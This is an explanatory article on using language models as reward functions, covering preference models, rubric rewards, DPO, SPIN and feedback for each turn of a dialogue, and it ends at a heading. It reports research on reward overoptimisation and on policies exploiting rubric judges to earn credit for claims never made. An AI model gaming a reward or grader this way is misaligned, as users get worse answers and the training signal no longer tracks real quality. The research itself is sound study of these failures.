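# Language models as reward functions: preference models, self-play fine-tuning (SPIN) and the need for feedback on every turn

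## Responses, rewards and units of feedback

Developers train chat assistants partly by scoring their responses. A reward function is a rule that assigns a number to a response in its context. A programmer can write such a rule by hand for arithmetic, but nobody knows how to write one for tact or helpfulness, so developers use a language model to compute the number. They use either a second model or the probabilities of the model being trained. All these methods need some record of what people or other models consider good, and these records differ in how much of a conversation each judgement covers. An annotator may compare two answers to a single question, while a customer may leave one rating for a whole conversation with a support bot. How far ratings of whole conversations can replace judgements of single answers is an open problem in training dialogue systems.

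### From next tokens to whole responses

A language model takes in text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To produce text, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it and runs the model again. The same numbers yield the probability of a whole response. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ with tokens $y_1$ to $y_n$, the chain rule of probability gives

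$$\pi(y \mid x) = \pi(y_1 \mid x)\cdot \pi(y_2 \mid x, y_1)\cdots \pi(y_n \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{n-1}).$$

A response of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 has probability 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36. Long responses have very small probabilities (about 0.015 for forty tokens at 0.9 each), so practitioners add the logarithms of the token probabilities instead of multiplying. The policy, written $\pi$, is the model in training, seen as a probability distribution over responses.

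After pretraining on huge amounts of text, a model only continues documents. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026) gives the example of a prompt that contains an article and an instruction to summarise it. The untuned model would probably continue the article. Supervised fine-tuning corrects this by training the model on prompts, each paired with a target response that a person or a stronger model has written. Training raises the log-probability of each token of the target response, given the prompt and the target's earlier tokens. The training objective doesn't include the log-probabilities of the prompt's own tokens.

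*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) expresses many training methods as a weight on each token's update. In supervised fine-tuning, that weight is 1 for every token of the target. The only judgement of quality is someone's choice of what to include in the dataset. The model is trained on examples of what to write, but never on poor answers marked as poor.

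### The penalised reward objective

A reward function $r(x, y)$ takes a prompt and a complete response and returns a number. With such a function in hand, developers can train on text that the policy has just written, and a low score can push a response's probability down. The standard objective, in the form that Wang and colleagues give, is to make the following as large as possible:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

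The inner expectation is the average score when the policy answers the prompt $x$, and the outer one averages over prompts from a collection $D$. The subtracted term penalises the policy for drifting from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, which is frozen and usually comes straight out of supervised fine-tuning. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution differs from another. It can be estimated by sampling responses from the policy and averaging the policy's log-probability minus the reference model's. The result is zero when the two models agree and very large when the policy gives high probability to text that the reference model gives almost none.

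The number $\beta$ sets how heavily drift from the reference model is penalized. Suppose there are only two possible responses, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of 0, and the reference model gives each a probability of one half. With $\beta = 1$, the best policy under the formula writes the better response about 73% of the time. Writing it every time would bring the full reward of 1 but a penalty of 0.69, leaving 0.31, which is less than the 0.5 that the unchanged reference model gets. With $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty is much weaker, and the best policy writes the better response more than 99.99% of the time.

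A divergence penalty keeps the policy close to the reference model because a learned reward function only approximates what people want. When training goes too far, according to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the score usually keeps rising while the real quality of the answers peaks and then declines. The policy may have learned to write long, confident answers that help nobody, or to repeat rare tokens that happen to raise the score. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic gave an early demonstration in 2022. They split a set of human preferences in half, fitted one reward model to each half, trained a policy against one of them and tracked its score on the other. The two scores agreed at first, but after about 150,000 training samples, gains on the first model no longer carried over to the second. A stronger penalty reduces the damage at a given distance from the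 reference model, but Lambert considers the problem unavoidable as long as the reward is a learned model. The book's September 2026 edition still describes the divergence penalty as the most popular way to constrain a policy.

### A conversation as contexts and turns

So far we have considered one prompt and one response, but in a dialogue the model responds many times. Let $a_t$ be the model's $t$-th response, or turn, and let $s_t$ be the context for it, which consists of all the user's messages up to that point and the model's own earlier turns. The whole conversation is a session. The table below shows an invented session in which a support assistant takes six turns. In the last column, an imaginary annotator who read the transcript has marked each turn as harmful (−1), neutral (0) or useful (+1).

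| $t$ | New in the context $s_t$ | The model's turn $a_t$ | Turn label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A customer's new coffee grinder arrived with a cracked lid, and she wants a new lid | Apologises and asks for the order number | 0 |
| 2 | She gives the number | Tells her to send the grinder back for a refund, which takes fourteen days | −1 |
| 3 | She repeats, with some irritation, that she only wants a lid | Apologises and finds the lid in stock | +1 |
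| 4 | She asks what it will cost | Explains that the warranty covers it | +1 |
| 5 | She gives a new delivery address | Confirms the address and gives Thursday as the delivery day | +1 |
| 6 | She thanks the assistant | Wishes her a good day | 0 |

In the survey afterwards, the customer gives the conversation 4 out of 5. This session score is a single number for all the turns in the table. With more work, an annotator could also label individual tokens. In turn 2, the tokens about returning the grinder and the refund would get −1, while the polite words around them would get 0. If each of the six turns has forty tokens, the conversation can have 240 token labels, six turn labels or one session score.

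The turn labels can't be worked out from the session score of 4. The customer may have taken a point off for turn 2, or turn 2 may have hardly bothered her and she took the point off for the cracked lid, which the assistant could not have prevented. Working out which actions led to a later result is called the credit assignment problem, and it is trivial with turn labels but hard with only a session score.

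Supervised fine-tuning doesn't need labels. Xiao and Zhu describe the usual procedure for dialogue, in which a program runs the model once over the whole transcript and computes the loss only on the tokens in the model's own turns. The grinder conversation therefore supplies six target responses. But training on it teaches the model to copy turn 2 as closely as turn 3.

*Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* (Lee et al., 2025) adapts the penalised objective to dialogue by replacing the prompt with $s_t$ and the response with $a_t$, so the reward becomes $r(s_t, a_t)$. The objective then needs a reward value for every turn on which the policy trains, which a survey at the end of the dialogue does not directly provide.

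In the standard set-up, as Lambert explains, prompts come from a fixed dataset and the model's response has no influence on the next prompt. This is a further simplification, because in real conversations the response affects what the user writes next. The customer wrote the irritated message in $s_3$ only because of what the assistant wrote in turn 2. If a developer takes $s_2$ from the transcript, has the policy write a better $a_2$ and scores that response alone, the training run never includes the calmer message that would have followed. Developers can instead treat the whole session as one long task, so that the consequences of each turn count, but the reward may then arrive only after the last turn.

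### Dense and sparse feedback

Researchers call feedback dense when it falls on many small units and sparse when it falls on few large ones. These terms mean little unless the writer names the unit, and papers do not always do so. In mathematics, for example, a process reward scores each step of a written solution, while an outcome reward scores only the end. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) lists process rewards as dense, but Wang and colleagues describe them as falling "sparsely at reasoning step boundaries". The two descriptions are compatible because every step receives a score but almost no tokens do.

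A single score per response is likewise sparse at one level and dense at another. Xiao and Zhu set the reward to zero at every token except the last, and *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that such a score does not show which tokens or reasoning steps contributed to the outcome. Within a session, though, one score per response is as dense as turn-level feedback can get, since the grinder conversation would have six scores for six turns. A method described as working with "sparse" rewards may therefore still need a score for every response, and so be unable to learn from a customer survey that rates only the whole session.

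Turns have a practical advantage over the steps of a solution because it is clear where each turn begins and ends. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) points out that deciding what counts as a step is non-trivial.

The source of the per-turn rewards also matters. One baseline in *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) splits a conversation's final reward among its turns using random weights that add up to one. The paper calls this a dense reward, and every turn does get a reward. But splitting the customer's 4 this way would give turn 2 a positive share like all the others, without adding any information about turn 2.

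Denser feedback is not necessarily better, even when it carries real information. According to the rubric survey, denser rewards speed up learning but may miss the quality of the whole, while sparser rewards capture that quality but make learning slower. Denser rewards can also take a lot of compute to produce. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) tested four dense-reward variants on models that learn to reason, and none beat a single reward for the final answer at equal training time.

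### Three ways for a language model to supply the reward

Zhong and colleagues sort reward models by how they produce a score, and turn 3 of the grinder conversation can show the difference.

To build a trained scorer, developers add a small output layer to a language model so that it returns a single number for $s_3$ and $a_3$ together. They typically fit it by collecting judgements of which of two responses to the same context is better and turning these into scores with a formula called the Bradley-Terry model. This kind of scorer is called a preference model.

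A prompted judge is a language model that writes its verdict as text. It receives the conversation up to turn 3 with an instruction to rate the last response or choose between two candidates, and a program extracts the verdict from its output. The judge may be a general-purpose model or one trained for judging. Developers can use a general-purpose model without first collecting comparisons, but they still have to check whether its ratings match people's judgments.

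The remaining way scores a response by the ratio between the probability that the policy gives it and the probability that the reference model gives it, so it needs no separate scorer. If training has made $a_3$ more probable than it was under the reference model, $a_3$ has a positive reward. This is usually called an implicit reward, and *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes it as a signal taken from the model's likelihood ratios before and after optimisation. Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN) uses this kind of reward. It takes an ordinary fine-tuning dataset and treats each target response as better than what the model itself writes for the same prompt.

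All three can score a single turn once built, but Lee and colleagues claim that both SPIN and preference modelling require dense or per-turn supervision. Their own data show how far ordinary records can fall short of that. Their video conversations between two people average 159.4 turns, counting both speakers, and for each conversation they use one answer from a survey afterwards about how positive or negative the participant had felt. We therefore have to establish which labels each method needs, on which unit, and whether recorded conversations contain them.

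## Preference models trained on comparisons

According to the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), annotators often find it easier to choose the better of two responses than to score either one, and their comparisons tend to be more reliable. The Bradley-Terry model turns such comparisons into scores. It comes from a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items that people had compared in pairs.

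### The Bradley-Terry model

Bradley and Terry gave each item $i$ a positive strength $p_i$ and set the probability that $i$ beats $j$ to $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. An item of strength 3 therefore beats an item of strength 1 three times out of four. Developers write the strength as $e^{r}$, so that the reward $r$ can be any number, positive or negative. For two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ to the same prompt $x$, dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{r(x,y_1)}$ gives

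$$P(y_1 \succ y_2\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

In turn 2 of the grinder conversation, the assistant told the customer to send the grinder back. An annotator might compare this reply with an alternative that offers to post a new lid. If the alternative has a reward of 1.4 and the actual reply has 0.4, the gap is 1, and the formula gives the alternative a 73% chance of being preferred. A gap of 0 would give 50%, and a gap of 3 about 95%.

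To fit the rewards, developers look for the values that make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. If the choices are independent, their joint probability is a product with one $\sigma$ term for each comparison. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and flipping the sign turns the search for a maximum into a search for a minimum. Writing $y_w$ for the winning response and $y_l$ for the losing one, the loss is

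$$\mathcal{L}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

The loss is 0.31 for a pair that the model ranks correctly with a gap of 1, 0.69 for a tie, and 1.31 for a pair that it ranks the wrong way round, with a gap of −1. The slope of the loss with respect to the gap is $\sigma(\text{gap})-1$, so training pushes the gap up with a strength of 0.27 for the correctly ranked pair and 0.73 for the wrongly ranked one. Pairs with a wide correct margin hardly affect training.

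This loss depends only on differences between rewards. As Lambert points out, adding the same constant to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Because both responses in a pair share a context, adding a different constant $c(x)$ for each context doesn't change the loss either. So comparisons alone can't establish that a score of 2 in one context is better than a score of 1 in another. Researchers have to choose a zero point by convention, for example by shifting the scores so that they average zero over the training data. *From Approximation to Emergence* therefore warns against reading the raw score as an absolute measure, and recommends checking a reward model by its accuracy on unseen pairs, its calibration and the behaviour it produces.

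The undetermined constant $c(x)$ does no harm when the prompts come from a fixed dataset, because it adds the same amount to the objective whatever the policy writes. But in a conversation, if a developer trains on the sum of the scores for all six turns, the constant for $s_3$ matters because the assistant's turn 2 helped determine $s_3$. A network that scores every context with the same weights is unlikely to produce wildly arbitrary constants, but the loss doesn't ensure that they are meaningful.

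A single score per response also cannot represent cyclic preferences. If annotators favour A over B, B over C and C over A, no three numbers can reproduce their choices. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) aims to fix this weakness. Lambert still considers the formula an approximation that often works well.

### From a language model to a single score

A language model computes a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token it reads. A preference model's output layer, called a linear head, computes the score by multiplying each number in the last token's hidden state by a weight and adding up the results. It uses the last token because that token's hidden state can depend on the whole context and response.

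During training, the network scores the winning and losing responses separately, each with the same context, and the loss is computed from the two scores. According to Lambert, developers most often make only one pass through the data, to avoid overfitting. The standard recipe uses only the output at the last token, as *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) notes, so the model gets no direct feedback on which part of a response was good.

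Each label compares two responses to the same context. In a dialogue, these are two versions of one turn, following the same conversation. An ordinary transcript contains no such pairs because it has only one response per context. The grinder conversation, for example, has six contexts with one response each. To get a label for turn 2, someone has to write or sample a second response to $s_2$, and a person or a judge has to compare the two. Comparing turn 2 with turn 3, or this session with one that another customer rated 5 out of 5, would not help because the contexts differ.

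Developers also need a fair number of comparisons to train a preference model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) found that reward models of every size tested did little better than guessing when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons.

### How overoptimisation sets in

Gao and colleagues mainly studied what happens when a policy gets very good at earning a high score. To measure how much this harms the responses, one has to know their true quality, and asking people is expensive. They therefore used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these. Then they optimised responses against a proxy and tracked the gold score.

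One of their methods was best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the policy writes $n$ responses and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The other was reinforcement learning. With both, the gold score first rose and then fell as optimisation went on. For best-of-$n$, they fitted the gold score with

$$R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad d^2=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n},$$

where $d^2$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the original policy, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. (This $\beta$ has nothing to do with the penalty weight of the same name.) With the invented values $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.2$, choosing the best of 16 responses gives a gold score of 0.99 and the best of 256 gives 1.22. The best of 60,000 gives only 1.16, so the extra candidates would have made things worse.

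Larger proxy reward models and more comparisons led to better gold scores. A divergence penalty did not measurably raise the gold score at a given distance from the original policy, and its effect was much like that of stopping training early. This is some evidence against the view that a stronger penalty reduces the damage at a given distance, although Gao and colleagues warned that their result could be sensitive to the training settings.

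Their models were versions of GPT-3, but researchers still use the set-up. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000. A curve based on the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons fitted the results well. This square root grows by only 40% over the whole range, so the benefit of adding comparisons probably shrinks quickly.

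### Compositional preference models

A standard preference model can pick up accidental patterns in its training pairs, and its single score doesn't show which ones. In *Compositional Preference Models for Aligning LMs*, Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) tried to solve both problems by limiting what the model can learn. Their method asks a language model simple questions about a response and learns only how much weight to give each answer.

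They chose 13 features by hand:

- helpfulness, specificity, understanding of the user's intent, factual accuracy, relevance and sufficient detail
- ease of understanding and readability
- bias, repetition, excessive length, and failure to consider the user's context or individual preferences

The language model rates the response from 1 to 10 on each feature, with one prompt per feature. The scales for the faults run from bad to good, so a 10 for bias means no bias. The response's length in tokens is a fourteenth input. The program then rescales each feature to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over the training data.

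Logistic regression supplies the weights. For every pair, the program subtracts the losing response's feature scores from the winner's, and it looks for the weights $\lambda_c$ that best predict the annotators' choices:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\Big(\sum_c \lambda_c\big[r_c(x,y_1)-r_c(x,y_2)\big]\Big).$$

This is still the Bradley-Terry model, but the reward must now be a weighted sum of the chosen features, which leaves 14 numbers to fit instead of billions.

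The two versions of turn 2 also provide a toy example with two features, using invented marks and weights. Suppose marks for considering the customer's context average 6 with a standard deviation of 2.5, and marks for detail average 5 with a standard deviation of 2.

| Feature | Weight | New lid: mark (rescaled) | Refund: mark (rescaled) | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Considers the context | 0.9 | 9 (1.2) | 4 (−0.8) | 0.9 × 2.0 = 1.8 |
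| Enough detail | 0.4 | 4 (−0.5) | 7 (1.0) | 0.4 × (−1.5) = −0.6 |

The preference model gives the offer of a lid a reward of 0.88 and the refund message a reward of −0.32. From this gap of 1.2, it predicts a 77% chance that an annotator will choose the lid. A developer can see that the refund message was more detailed but scored lower because it ignored what the customer wanted.

In the real models, the weights are harder to interpret. With GPT-3.5 as the rater, the largest weights on one dataset went to helpfulness (0.246), detail (0.235) and factual accuracy (0.187). With the smaller model Flan-T5-XL, the largest weight went to considering the context (0.420), and helpfulness fell to 0.037. The weight for readability changed sign, from 0.184 to −0.120. Most of the features are positively correlated, so the regression can shift weight from one to another without changing its predictions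 much. It is therefore risky to treat a single weight as a measure of how much people value that quality.

### What the compositional models achieved

Go and colleagues took 20,000 single-turn examples each from HH-RLHF, which contains human comparisons of an AI assistant's replies, and SHP, which contains comparisons of people's replies to Reddit posts. As a baseline, they trained a standard preference model on the same examples by adding a linear head to Flan-T5-XL (3 billion parameters).

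To test the models, they had a smaller Flan-T5 with 780 million parameters write 16 responses to each prompt. Each preference model selected the response it rated highest, and Claude 2 compared that response with one drawn at random from the same 16. The table gives the share of comparisons that the selected response won. It also includes results for the Flan-T5 helpfulness rating alone and for a reference model that others had trained on larger datasets.

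| Model that picked the response | HH-RLHF | SHP |
|---|---|---|
| Compositional, GPT-3.5 features | 0.810 | 0.672 |
| Compositional, Flan-T5 features | 0.742 | 0.580 |
| Standard preference model | 0.588 | 0.564 |
| Flan-T5 helpfulness rating alone | 0.707 | not reported |
| Reference model with more training data | 0.829 | 0.619 |

On HH-RLHF, the compositional model clearly beat the standard model built on the same Flan-T5. On SHP, the two differed by only 0.016, well within the standard errors of about 0.04. The GPT-3.5 version did best on SHP, but the researchers ran it only once and the other two ten times.

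Most of the gain on HH-RLHF seems to come from asking a language model for even one rating. The helpfulness rating alone reached 0.707, far above the standard model, and using all 14 features added only 0.035. Six features gave 0.754, slightly more than the full set. Go and colleagues suspect that their dataset was too small for the standard model to learn well, and the result for the reference model supports this. So the method looks most useful when comparisons are scarce. Go and colleagues also fitted pairs of models, one to each half of the data, and compared their scores. The compositional pairs agreed closely from about 500 examples onwards.

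They also repeated the gold-and-proxy test, with the reference models as gold. If the proxy is sound, the average gold score should keep rising as the proxy picks from more candidates. The rank correlation between the two scores was 0.926 on HH-RLHF and 0.928 on SHP for the Flan-T5 features, but only 0.665 and 0.057 for the standard model. The GPT-3.5 features reached 0.997 and 0.981, but on a much easier test, because cost limited that version to 16 candidates while the others went up to 256.

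Even selecting from 256 candidates applies mild optimization pressure compared with the 60,000 that Gao and colleagues tried. The experiment also used no reinforcement learning, which can move a policy much further from where it started. The policy was tiny by today's standards, the evaluator was an automatic one from 2023, and the gold models were learned approximations of human preferences.

The experiments also covered only one turn at a time, and the method can divide a judgement among qualities but can't divide credit between turns. In the toy case, it could separate context from detail within turn 2 only because someone had compared two versions of that turn. A developer could instead rate whole transcripts for politeness or problem-solving and fit the weights to the customers' session scores. The developer might then learn from the weights that good problem-solving goes with high scores,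 but not whether turn 2 or turn 5 had lowered a particular score.

### Features and rubrics found automatically

People chose the 13 features by guessing what matters. Bravansky, Kubon and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Featurization*, instead had GPT-4o propose features from 1,000 preferred responses per dataset. They removed near-duplicates and kept the features whose descriptions most helped another language model predict the original texts. GPT-4 then rated responses on these features, and a regression adapted from the earlier method set the features' weights.

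With 50 automatic features, the model predicted 68.1% of human choices on HH-RLHF and 67.9% on SHP. The 14 handmade features used by Go and colleagues gave 68.9% and 65.9%. Automatic discovery can roughly match the handmade features, though with only 14 features it fell 3.4 points short on HH-RLHF. Adding automatic features improved accuracy but not the responses the model picked. On SHP, the win rate fell from 68.5% with 14 features to 55% with 50.

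Another approach is to search for features inside a trained reward model. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) splits the model's internal activity into many features and has GPT-4o name them from the texts that activate them. One feature responds to calculations and programming, and another to ethical considerations such as privacy.

Since 2025, much of this work has moved to rubrics, which are lists of written criteria. In *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025) give a language model a pair of responses and ask it for criteria that explain the human choice. If a judge using these criteria doesn't pick the response the human chose, they revise the criteria, up to ten times. A selection step then removes overlapping criteria. After 70 pairs, new criteria mostly repeated old ones, and the researchers grouped the remaining 60 or so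 criteria under five headings.

With this rubric, the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B was right in 80.91% of cases on the RewardBench 2 benchmark. A reward model of the same size, trained on 26 million pairs, scored 78.20%. Xie and colleagues say this reduces the data needed roughly 370,000-fold. That figure overstates the method's benefit, because Qwen3-8B already scored 74.37% without any rubric. With an existing handwritten prompt it reached 78.93%, beating the trained model without using any of the 70 pairs. The best trained model in their comparison scored 86.50%.

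This rubric goes into a judge's prompt and has no fitted weights. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) uses fitted weights again. It builds a bank of criteria from preference pairs, has a judge compare both responses on each criterion, and learns from the results which few criteria should count. Its form is close to that of a compositional preference model with automatically chosen features.

Automatically found criteria can also be too vague to capture what is special about a dataset. *PReMISE* (2026) audited several sources of rubrics, including an earlier method that infers principles from people's choices. That method's criteria applied 4.6 percentage points more often to prompts outside their source dataset than to prompts within it.

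### Rubrics as training rewards

Developers now use rubrics directly as rewards in reinforcement learning. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a language model reads a reference answer and writes 7 to 20 weighted criteria for each prompt. A judge then checks which criteria a response meets, and in the simplest version the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. Unlike the weights in a compositional preference model, these do not come from human comparisons.

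Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, argue that simply adding up the criteria a response meets loses information, because two responses can meet quite different criteria and get the same total. The researchers instead use a model from educational testing that estimates a response's overall quality from its pattern of passes and failures. In their experiments with a small policy, this raised the average score by 1.7 points over a standard training method.

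A more serious problem is that policies learn to exploit the rubric. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions. One judge supplied the rewards, and a panel of three stronger models checked them. At regular intervals, the researchers measured what share of the criteria newly credited by the training judge were rejected by all three panel models. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share grew from 39% to 65% on medical questions. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%. The weaker judge often accepted a response that met only half of a two-part criterion, or credited a claim that the response had never made.

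A better judge did not make up for gaps in the rubric. After medical training with the stronger judge, panel members who used the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. When the same models judged overall quality without the rubric, they preferred the original model on 78.4%. The trained model's answers had become more complete, but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% depended on avoiding errors or other faults. Mahmoud and colleagues caution that they have shown a correlation, not a cause, and that their reference judges are also language models.

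These results cast doubt on the earlier claim that sensible, readable features protect a preference model from exploitation. Go and colleagues included features for excessive length and repetition, but in the GPT-3.5 version on HH-RLHF, these received weights of only 0.016 and 0.014, while length in tokens received a positive weight of 0.101. Training a policy hard against that model would have encouraged rambling responses. Go and colleagues did not train a policy with reinforcement learning in that study, so the 2023 results don't show how well the method would have resisted exploitation.

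Researchers are trying to make rubrics harder to exploit. Some update the criteria during training. *RubricArmor* (2026) argues that these updates address only exploits the policy has already used, and instead tries to find weaknesses before training starts. Testing any of these methods requires a measure of quality separate from the rubric. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a stronger judge from a different model family, but acknowledges that this judge is not ground truth either.

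## The reward implied by a model's own probabilities

Developers have to fit a preference model, which is a second network, before they can train the policy. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed how to skip that network and fit the policy directly to the comparisons. The algebra behind direct preference optimisation (DPO) also turns a trained policy into a reward function. Self-play fine-tuning scores responses with the same reward.

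### Deriving the DPO loss

DPO starts from the penalised objective, in which the policy earns a reward $r(x,y)$ and pays for drifting from the reference model. For a single prompt, the policy that maximises this objective is

$$\pi_r(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The best policy multiplies the reference probability of each response by a factor that grows with the reward, and dividing by $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

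$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

Substituting this reward into the objective gives $\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_r)$ for any policy $\pi$. The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the divergence is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi_r$, so no other policy does better.

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a real language model, because the sum runs over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{20}$ possible four-token responses.

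The earlier example had two responses with rewards 1 and 0, reference probabilities of one half each, and $\beta=1$. The best policy gives the responses probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27, so the logs of their ratios to the reference probabilities are 0.38 and −0.62. Adding $\log Z$, which is 0.62, to both numbers returns the original rewards. Even before this step, the two numbers differ by 1, just as the rewards do.

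The gap is all that the Bradley-Terry model needs. Both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt, so $\beta\log Z(x)$ appears in both rewards and cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Rafailov and colleagues put what remains into the usual loss for preference models, with the policy in training in place of $\pi_r$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

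Training usually starts with the policy equal to the reference model, so every log ratio is initially zero and every pair has a loss of 0.69. Each update raises the log-probability of the winning response relative to the losing one, although both can fall. As with a preference model, the update is larger when the losing response currently has the higher score. In the 2023 experiments, a version without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

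With DPO, developers don't need to train a separate preference model or use reinforcement learning, but they still need the same data that a preference model requires, which is pairs of responses to the same context, labelled to show which is better.

### The trained policy as a reward function

The implicit reward of a response is the part of the formula that a program can compute:

$$\hat r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

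To score a response, the program runs both models over it, subtracts the reference model's log-probability from the trained model's and multiplies by $\beta$. The response can come from any source, including a person. Rafailov and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, for any reward function there is a policy whose implicit reward has the same gaps between responses to the same prompt.

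The missing term $\beta\log Z(x)$ is an example of the constant $c(x)$, which comparisons leave undetermined. So an implicit reward, like a preference model's score, can only rank responses within one context. The missing term is large in contexts where the reference model already tends to write good responses.

The sign of the score can also mislead, because a negative score doesn't prove that a response is bad. The implicit reward averaged over the reference model's own responses equals $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, which is never positive. Developers often fine-tune the reference model on the winning responses before DPO, so even those responses can lose probability during DPO. In a 2024 experiment by Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, the implicit rewards of winners and losers both fell while the gap between them grew.

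In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared how well the implicit reward and a preference model with a linear head rank responses they were not trained on. Both used the same base models, comparisons and loss. In one test, the prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The winners were four handwritten responses that agreed, and the losers were four that disagreed. Both kinds of reward model ranked these perfectly. When the researchers paraphrased the responses, the linear-head models still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit rewards ranked only about 2% of pairs correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

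This happens because the probabilities of all tokens at each position add up to 1, so making one wording more likely can make a synonym less likely. A linear head computes the reward from hidden states, which tend to be similar for texts with similar meanings. Razin and colleagues found a milder form of this weakness in six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters that they trained on ordinary chat comparisons. The implicit rewards did worse than linear heads on paraphrased and translated responses, but as well or better on maths and code, which were very different from the training data.

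They also showed that a policy can judge responses it can't write. A model with 1 billion parameters learned to tell whether a route through a graph visits every point exactly once and returns to its start. It ranked 99.3% of new pairs correctly but generated no correct routes.

### From one label to a number for every token

Because the log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, the implicit reward is one too:

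$$\hat r(x,y)=\sum_{t}\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})},$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before $y_t$. An annotator who has only compared whole responses thereby supplies the training for a model that gives a number to every token.

Suppose that an annotator preferred "I'll send a lid" to "I'll send a refund", and that each word is one token. The probabilities in the table are invented, and $\beta=1$.

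| Token | Reference probability | Policy probability | Token score |
|---|---|---|---|
| I'll | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| send | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| a | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| lid (winner) | 0.10 | 0.40 | 1.39 |
| refund (loser) | 0.20 | 0.04 | −1.61 |

The winner's four scores add up to 2.08. This equals the natural log of 8, because the whole response is eight times as probable under the policy (0.048) as under the reference model (0.006). The loser's scores add up to 0.69 − 1.61 = −0.92. The gap is 3.00, so the Bradley-Terry formula gives the winner a 95% chance of being preferred.

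The first three tokens are the same in both responses, so their scores cancel and this pair gives no direct evidence about "send". The score of 0.69 for "send" has to come from other data, perhaps a pair in which "I'll send a lid" beat "I'll ask my manager". Training can assign credit to particular tokens because different pairs of responses diverge at different points. With enough comparisons, the data would determine the best policy's probability for every whole response, and therefore for every token. Real datasets contain only a few responses per prompt, so the network has to estimate the other probabilities by generalising from other prompts.

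### What a token score measures

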